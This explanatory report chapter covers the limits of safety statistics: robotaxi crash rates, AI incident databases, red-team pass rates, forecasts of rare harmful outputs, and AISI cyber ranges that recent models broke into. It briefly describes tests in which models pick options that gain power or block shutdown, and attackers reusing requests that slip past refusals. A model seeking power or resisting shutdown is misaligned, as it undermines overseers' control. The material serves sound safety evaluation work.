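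The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers used crash reports that companies had filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile.

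The injury result is close to Waymo's own. The results for all crashes varied more by city, with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage.

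Another possible objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars still had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for bodily injury.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers. At the 2024 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Over that distance, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about 16 percent of the time, so even a count that low would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer.

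If robotaxis' death rate is 80 percent below RAND's human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach this distance around the end of 2027. Until then, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The low rate of serious injuries is also encouraging if serious and fatal crashes have similar causes.

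### When a past crash rate is a good forecast

Waymo's crash rate is informative because the company counts its miles, has to report its crashes, and can compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets. The rate is useful for forecasting only if the cars also keep doing much the same thing. Even for cars, each of these conditions holds only partly.

A crash rate can't be calculated without mileage, but NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and not miles. According to Scanlon and colleagues, only Waymo has published enough mileage data to calculate one. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, that a driver would probably have reported to the police, but it could not tell whether 50 was high or low for the distance the cars drove. IIHS considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

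The reports also need enough detail to distinguish one kind of failure from another. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. The monitor can err by intervening when there is no danger or by failing to intervene when there is. If the log records only that it made four mistakes, assessors can't tell how many were needless interventions and how many were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when trying to use it cautiously.

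Mandatory reporting works only if companies report incidents fully. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

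The crash also shows how a rare fault can go unnoticed over a small number of miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles. In its recall notice, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of driving 5 million miles without such a crash is between 61 and 95 percent.

Some faults don't show up in a crash rate. In December 2025, after its cars had driven well over 100 million miles, Waymo recalled their software because they had illegally passed stopped school buses. Cameras on buses in Austin had recorded many of the violations. The cars hit no one, so the useful warning came from the near misses rather than the crash rate.

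Software updates make a driving record harder to interpret, because the software now on the road differs from the software that drove many of the miles. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions. Suppose its latest version had driven 20 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that version's death rate could still be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times RAND's human rate.

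Discarding all earlier miles would be too strict, since most updates change only part of the system and are meant to improve it. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to updates by having the assessor state how the failure rates before and after a change are likely to be related. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. Waymo's steady results over many releases are good evidence that its checks usually catch bad updates. Waymo does not rely on the crash record to approve a new version, which must pass separate tests before release.

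Driving in new places can change the crash risk even when the software stays the same. Scanlon and colleagues cite research showing that Waymo first drove in parts of San Francisco where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to over 30 percent above the average. A crash forecast based on the early miles would have been too low for reasons unrelated to the software, so Waymo adjusts its benchmark by location.

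Self-driving cars also start with a short record in each new city. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in three cities, but by the rule of three, some of these results are much stronger evidence than others.

| City | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Upper bound, per million miles | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
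| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is enough on its own to show that it is safer than human drivers there, but its record in Atlanta does not yet rule out a crash rate worse than theirs. Confidence in Waymo's safety in Atlanta therefore has to come from its record in the other cities.

Freeways are a larger change. Waymo leaves them out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Higher speeds make crashes more severe, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence about freeway deaths.

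The calculations also treat each mile as an independent trial, although thousands of cars share the same software and can make the same mistake on the same day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more additional testing is needed after failures in consecutive miles than after the same number of scattered failures. A bad software update could cause failures to cluster in this way.

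Despite these gaps, Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars will cause few injuries next year on the streets where they already drive. General-purpose AI models meet far fewer of the conditions. Developers can count requests, but a request may involve fixing a typo or controlling a company's servers, so the count is a much poorer measure of exposure than miles. AI companies have no general duty to report harm like the one California has imposed on self-driving car companies since 2014, and test results cannot replace such reports. Users keep finding new tasks for the models, and developers release stronger versions within months and give them more access. For many of these tasks, nobody knows how often a person would cause the same harm. A car's design also limits the damage from one failure far more than the design of an agent that can run code on many computers does. A million harmless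 requests therefore support a forecast only for similar requests to a similar model with similar access.

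## Public databases of AI incidents

For most kinds of AI, nobody keeps records as good as California's crash reports for self-driving cars. The closest substitutes are public databases built mainly from news stories. Their incident counts rose in 2025 and 2026, which could mean that AI is doing more harm per use, that people are using it more, or that journalists are paying it more attention.

### How three databases count

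The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review the submissions and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of an annual review of the field, reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database's roundups of new entries show that growth continued in 2026.

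| Period | New entries | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August to October 2025 | 101 | AI Incident Database |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | Atherton (2026) |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | Atherton |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | Atherton |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | AI Incident Database |

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event. Language models sort these into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated news. Another model then merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

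The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 18,100 in early October, a rate of roughly 700 new entries a month. AI News reports a peak of 435 incidents a month in January 2026, though that figure may leave out hazards. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so people could use the monitor to argue either that harm is rising or that it is falling.

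MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents so far. Because these incidents are already in the database, adding the two totals would count them twice.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused on purpose has risen. This is roughly what we would expect if models were improving and more people were misusing them. But the number of incidents of one kind can grow even as their share falls. For example, if a lack of capability caused 40 of 100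 incidents one year and 60 of 300 a few years later, its share would halve while the number of incidents rose by half.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harmful events per use × share of those events recorded

The databases supply only the left side. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Chen and colleagues, and a companion paper, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), both warn that a raw count mixes the three factors on the right. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, which is consistent with very different changes in harm per use.

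| Amount of AI use | Share of harmful events recorded | Implied change in harm per use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | +55 percent |
| Doubled | Unchanged | −22 percent |
| Doubled | Doubled | −61 percent |
| Doubled | Halved | +55 percent |

The companion paper proposes asking a narrower question, such as how often one type of system causes one type of harm, and estimating the trends in harm and use separately. Its categories for the result include "escalating", "receding" and "unclassifiable", and the last seems right for AI as a whole.

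Reporting delays make recent periods look safer than they were. Suppose 100 harmful events occur in one year and 200 in the next. If editors have entered all of the first year's events but only half of the second's, the database shows 100 for each year and hides the increase. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found that such delays gave a false impression that cyber incidents were becoming less frequent. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps revising its counts for past years.

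The delay also varies by type of incident. For self-driving cars, Chen and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people), the median since 2021 was one day. These figures exaggerate the difference, because very late reports raise an average much more than a median. Even so, a recent month's data will tend to cover deepfakes more completely than incidents involving self-driving cars.

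Editors' choices also affect the count. In the roundup for May to July 2026, Atherton describes noticing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searching for earlier cases there. That search helped produce 15 of the 148 new entries, including 14 of the 25 on political influence. The Kosovo entries equal more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

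In February 2026 Atherton wrote in a roundup that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Chen and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian ran an article whose headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". The article publicized a database that is itself built from news, and such coverage may lead people to notice and report more cases.

The OECD's monitor can also count warnings about AI as hazards. Its entries for September 14, 2026 include a warning from China's spy chief and an appeal for regulation from the UN's human rights commissioner. Two entries dated September 12 cover the same call by AI company leaders to slow development. The OECD says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries, so the monitor can count a story several times if it stays in the news.

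Other harms never reach a database. One 2026 entry concerns an allegation that a company's hiring tools secretly scored people, and job applicants cannot report a score they do not know about. A customer who loses money because of a bug may never learn that AI wrote the code. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

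Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, often cannot see what goes wrong. Developers can also miss failures in their own tests. After an OpenAI security test went wrong in summer 2026, developers found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

The number of real harms is therefore almost certainly higher than the number in the AI Incident Database. The bias in the trend is harder to judge. The count overstates the increase if journalists and editors catch a growing share of harms, and understates it if a growing share happens inside companies or on private computers. Both could be true at once for different kinds of AI.

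### An example from software security

The number of incidents can also rise while the rate stays the same. Suppose AI tools help researchers find more security flaws in software, so they record 50,000 one year and 100,000 the next. If attackers exploit 1 percent of each year's flaws, the number exploited rises from 500 to 1,000.

If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, attackers use, for example, 1,000 flaws instead of 500. A security team that watched only the exploited share would see no change, although it might have twice as many attacks to prepare for. The steady share would still suggest that the extra flaws are not especially attractive to attackers, at least not yet. The share for the latest year could rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded last week.

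The doubling wouldn't mean that software had become twice as dangerous either, because many of the newly recorded flaws might have been in programs for years before AI tools helped someone find them. If developers fix these flaws before attackers find them, software could be safer after a year with a record number of discoveries. AI incident counts are ambiguous in the same way when better detection raises them.

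### A test against California's crash reports

Chen and colleagues tested whether statistical methods could extract a reliable signal from the AI Incident Database anyway. They borrowed an idea from public health. During an epidemic, officials rarely know exactly how many people are infected, but they can often tell whether an outbreak is starting, spreading or settling down, and choose measures to match. The researchers defined six such phases for AI harms:

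1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a low rate.
3. Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate is high and stable.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and minor.

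A rare harm might call only for monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one might justify mandatory reports or audits. The researchers assigned phases automatically, based on how the level of incidents compared with the series' own average and whether the recent trend was upward. In the simplest cases, they put a month without incidents in the first phase and treated a clearly rising trend as rapid expansion.

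They applied the rules to self-driving car incidents in the database and, separately, to the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. If the database were a good guide to the underlying risk, the two sources should usually have given the same phase, but they matched in only 13 of 85 months (15.3 percent).

Some agreement would occur by chance. If two weather forecasters each predict a dry day 90 percent of the time, purely at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of days. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

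kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Given how often each source produced each phase, chance alone would have made the car data agree in 9.7 percent of months, so

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

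The test was harsh because the database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so those months could not match. But the phases agreed only a third of the time even in the other 39 months. The database also included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, so the two sources did not cover quite the same cars. The result is still strong evidence against inferring monthly changes in risk from a news-based count.

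In California, where mileage data were available, the number of incidents was nearly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles declined. Chen and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the evidence for a decline in the rate is weak, because a trend that large would arise by chance about 27 percent of the time.

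People who read the reports did better than the formulas. From the database's articles, the researchers identified Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after its crash in October 2023, which helped them find the period of greatest risk. They had also analyzed the state's data, so the test was not blind. The dates also mark changes in how much the cars drove rather than in how safely. But a reader who knows the industry can at least tell that a new fleet has arrived, which cannot be learned from a monthly count.

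No official record of deepfake incidents exists for comparison. Chen and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for use, they counted the programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools, giving older bookmarks less weight. They adjusted for media attention using internet searches for "deepfake". They then used an algorithm to find changepoints, dates when the average of the adjusted series shifted. The algorithm added a changepoint only if doing so improved the fit by more than a set penalty.

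The most important shift came in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Over the remaining 43 months, the adjusted signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline and did not return to its earlier level. The result held under changes to the penalty and other settings. But bookmarks measure how many programmers are interested in a tool, not how many fakes people make with it, so the finding is better evidence of a lasting shift in reported incidents than of a rise in harm per use.

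Choosing the phase also required judgment. The automatic rules put deepfakes after March 2022 in the "endemic and mitigated" phase. The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. In their summary for ICML, a machine learning conference, they describe the scheme's purpose as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

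Experts can also disagree about incidents they have read closely. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their weighted kappa for severity, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that trends in incident severity are even less certain than trends in incident counts.

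### What incident records are good for

A database can be useful without measuring a rate. Engineers can learn from one well-documented failure how a system went wrong, and fix the cause without knowing how often such failures occur. A single case can also prompt companies and regulators to act. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its self-driving operations and several states opened investigations. Chen and colleagues contrast this case with deepfake tools, which no company could recall because anonymous users had copied them thousands of times.

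They did find a large fall in the adjusted deepfake signal after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but no comparable improvement after broad measures such as the EU's AI Act. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the policy caused the fall, but it suggests that incident records may help people find where a rule could work, such as on a platform that can remove fakes.

Records can also help the makers of a new product find old failures that resemble its risks. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that matches AI products with past incidents. It draws on 10,443 products and on 2,034 incidents from another public database, AIAAIC. A language model describes each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The system then scores each incident:

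relevance = S(sum of the weights of matching features + weight × similarity of the descriptions + constant)

S converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The user receives the five highest-scoring incidents, with an explanation of how something similar might happen with the new product. Developers of a medical chatbot could therefore learn about a failure in another field whose cause could also affect their product.

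In comparisons judged by a language model, RiskLens beat a generic alternative 86.2 percent of the time, and 85.3 percent of the time on products from the following 20 months. Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people familiar with AI to try it and added 13 features based on their comments, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The expanded version won 91.4 percent of comparisons under revised criteria.

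These are good results for a search tool, but they don't show that RiskLens can forecast incidents, because nobody tested whether the recommended incidents later happened to the products. A language model also supplied the relevance ratings used in training, so the win rates mostly measure how well one model's ratings match another's, although the researchers checked a sample against human judgments. Someone also has to decide which past cases resemble the new one, a problem UBS had when it treated mortgage tranches as corporate bonds. An incident from a different field may help with an unfamiliar product, but the system cannot retrieve a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

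### Designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine industries where accidents can be serious, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond independent databases. The paper draws on these cases and earlier research to set out seven design choices for AI incident reporting systems.

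| Design choice | Main options |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders; to a company or a government body |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far events must have gone | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm |
| Duty to report | Voluntary or mandatory |
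| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

The goal affects most of the other choices. People are more willing to describe their own mistakes if they don't expect a fine, but accountability requires an authority that can impose one. Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals, and suggest that governments may need separate ones. Their model for learning is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator gave the job of running it to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. This encourages reports, but it also means that the count may rise because people trust the system more, rather than because flying has become more dangerous.

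Mandatory reports are easier to compare over time if the rules stay the same. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim knew of four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specifically for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since passed the RAISE Act. TIME notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the thresholds in the EU and California. Matias and Zhang object that New York's law defines the models it covers by the resources needed to train them, which are a poor guide to the autonomy and tools that people later give an agent. They also think the law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

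Collecting reports from more groups would catch more harms. Wei and Heim use the example of pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and several government agencies all contribute information because no single group sees every case. AI harms are probably at least as scattered. But adding new groups of reporters would raise the count even if harm stayed the same, so a regulator would need to track each source separately to see a trend.

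Wei and Heim designed their framework for learning and accountability, and none of its seven choices concerns how much people use AI. To calculate an incident rate as well, a regulator would have to collect figures on use, broken down by task and by the access people give the models. Developers already have some of these figures for models they run themselves, but nobody has them for open-weight models.

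## Red-team pass rates and the scale of deployment

Developers can learn how a model fails before release, without waiting for incident reports. They can red-team it, which means trying to make it fail or do harm, or they can run it on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. The result is usually a pass rate.

A red-team pass rate has a clear advantage over an incident rate because it measures the model that people are about to use instead of its predecessors. But testers mostly ask about failures they have seen before, so the pass rate still reflects past failures.

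### From test answers to harm in use

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot would help with fraud. A typical test has four steps.

1. Testers write 1,000 requests that the chatbot should refuse, or have another model write them.
2. They send each request to the chatbot, often only once.
3. A person, a keyword search or a language model marks each answer as safe or unsafe.
4. The testers count the safe answers. If there are 990, the pass rate is 99 percent.

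Anyone who concludes from the test that the chatbot will help with 1 percent of fraud attempts is assuming that the test requests resemble the ones real users send, that the chatbot behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that people who want to commit fraud don't learn from their failed attempts. Anyone who uses pass rates to compare the danger of two models also has to assume that their failures are equally serious.

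Yu and colleagues suggest a partial correction for tests that don't resemble use:

harmful answers per query = failure rate in the test × share of real queries that are of this type

Claude 3 Haiku failed on 4.9 percent of hateful requests, and such requests made up 0.14 percent of queries in a collection of real conversations, so the formula gives about 69 harmful answers per million queries, or 69,000 per billion. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the data on use. For violent and sexual requests, the paper's results match its formula only if the two categories' shares of queries are swapped. Harmful answers to sexual requests would be about six times as common as harmful answers to violent ones with the shares as printed, but about a tenth as common with the shares swapped.

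The correction also holds the mix of requests fixed, which is reasonable for people who get a harmful answer by accident but not for people who are trying to get one. In the fraud test, ten of the 1,000 requests worked, so the pass rate was 99 percent and someone picking a request at random would succeed 1 percent of the time. A person who has learned which ten work would succeed far more often, and could tell others, without any change in the pass rate.

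On the severity of harm, Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-5 is better at almost everything, but it may be more dangerous because, unlike GPT-2, it has enough knowledge to help design a weapon.

### What most benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 benchmarks (81 percent) test only known risks, 33 look for new examples of familiar risks, and two search for unforeseen risks. The other five test for problems that researchers know well from other parts of machine learning but rarely treat as safety risks, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data.

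Most of the benchmarks also report results in a form that gives little information about risk. The 79 percent that rely on pass-or-fail scoring typically give a single figure with no margin of error, and some call it a probability. Of the 36 that distinguish degrees of harm, only 14 justify their scale with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Only 72 of the 210 explicitly state their blind spots.

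Testing known risks is still worthwhile, because much of next year's harm will probably be of familiar kinds, and a fixed set of questions allows a fair comparison between models. But questions that covered everything last year's models could do may not cover what a stronger model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the tools and systems people connect it to. It also notes that most organizations do not list possible misuses systematically.

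The pass rate on a fixed test can also rise without the model becoming safer. Developers train models on ever larger parts of the internet, so a model may already have seen the test questions. And if developers choose between versions of a model by their pass rates, they will tend to pick one that does well on the test, even if it does less well elsewhere.

### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

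Even if the tests perfectly resembled real use, there would be too few of them to rule out rare failures. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
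| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. But testers should also expect a clean result from a model that fails rarely. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99 percent chance of passing all of 10,000 tests, and it will still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

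The right-hand column usually overstates the number of failures for red-team tests, because most people never ask a chatbot for anything like the test requests. If one query in 10,000 is of the tested kind, a billion queries include 100,000 of them, and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 gives 30 failures instead of 300,000. Those 30 failures would be negligible if the model gave rude answers, but not if it gave working instructions for a weapon.

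*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical safety tests at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. That gap is too large to close by writing more test queries.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the rare failures instead. Their method relies on the randomness in how language models generate text, which means a model that refuses a request once might comply on the thousandth attempt. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the harmful behavior. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

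Like near misses, elicitation probabilities show how close a model came to failing tests that it passed. A model will nearly always pass whether a query has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a billion chance of eliciting harm, but at 1 in 1,000 it is much closer to a failure.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst queries, and the more queries people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues turned to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

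score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. For many kinds of data, the highest scores increase in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, n:

score of the worst query among n = c + k × ln n

The researchers fit the constants c and k to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. Under this formula, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

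Suppose testers measure the elicitation probability, p, of 1,000 queries. The highest is 1 in 10,000. The tenth-highest, which is roughly what they would expect as the highest among 100 queries, is 1 in a million. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 has therefore reduced −ln p for the worst query by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, the forecast is as follows.

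| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one elicits the behavior |
| --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2 percent |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7 percent |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5 percent |

If the testers had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have reported a pass rate of 100 percent.

Harm can also come from many queries that are each very unlikely to elicit it. The chance of at least one harmful answer is

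1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 independent queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. Jones and colleagues likewise found in their data that the total risk could be high even though no single query was especially dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make the substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as the test and up to 90,000 others to simulate deployment, then compared the forecast for the worst query with the measured result.

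The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did worse. It also underestimated the true value 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. This difference matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

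The average error was a factor of about 50, which is larger than these results might suggest. If 72 percent of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a miss that large might mean confusing one chance in a billion with one in a million. In absolute terms, the average error was less than 2 percentage points.

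The method also worked for behavior that no user had asked for. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, give the model more power or keep people from shutting it down. They then varied the instructions a company might give the model, such as to act as a health assistant. Forecasts of how much the worst instructions would affect the model's choices were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options is a rather weak guide to what it would do as an agent.

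The forecasts have two more serious limits. First, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating them. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but a line fitted to ten points becomes less reliable the further it is extended. Second, they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. In actual use, attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers find new tasks for a model. The researchers suggest repeating the forecast with fresh queries while a model is in use, which would help with both problems.

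The method therefore addresses one of the three factors in expected harm, the number of uses. It estimates how one model's failures will grow as more people use it for the same things. The testers have to start again when the developer releases a stronger model.

### A network that one model never broke into

Red-team results can change abruptly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into, so a failed attempt is the reassuring result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the institute's hardest range so far, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the number of runs.

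| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, which had stronger defenses than its earlier ranges and no deliberate way in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

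*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. One standard Windows defense was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

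Some conditions made the test harder, and AISI pointed out that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The older model failed on the same range, so the favorable conditions can't explain the difference between the two models. Chance can't explain it either, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78 percent at 95 percent confidence.

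### Why success can jump from none to all

When a task has many steps, a moderate improvement in a model's reliability on each step can cause a sudden rise in its success on the whole task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90 percent of the time will finish the attack only 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it will finish 72 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 97 percent of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step or find another route, but the basic effect remains. A record of failures on the whole task may therefore not show that a model is close to succeeding.

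AISI's easier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The number of steps completed rises before the number of completed attacks, so it gives an earlier warning, much as elicitation probabilities do for harmful answers.

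Tests of separate skills also showed a more gradual change between the two OpenAI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes tasks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Medium | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Hard | 17 percent | 39 percent |
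| Elite | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's Zero Energy results alone gave no sign of what was coming, but these scores show that the model already had some of the relevant skills. They also suggest caution about the zero in the bottom row, since GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on Zero Energy.

One could allow for growth by extrapolating from past progress, but the estimated growth rate can be out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had changed its estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80 percent reliability, and newer models then exceeded that projection. Over a year, the earlier estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the later one by a factor of 5.9. An allowance based on the earlier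 estimate would have been too small, though still better than none.

### A higher refusal rate on a more capable model

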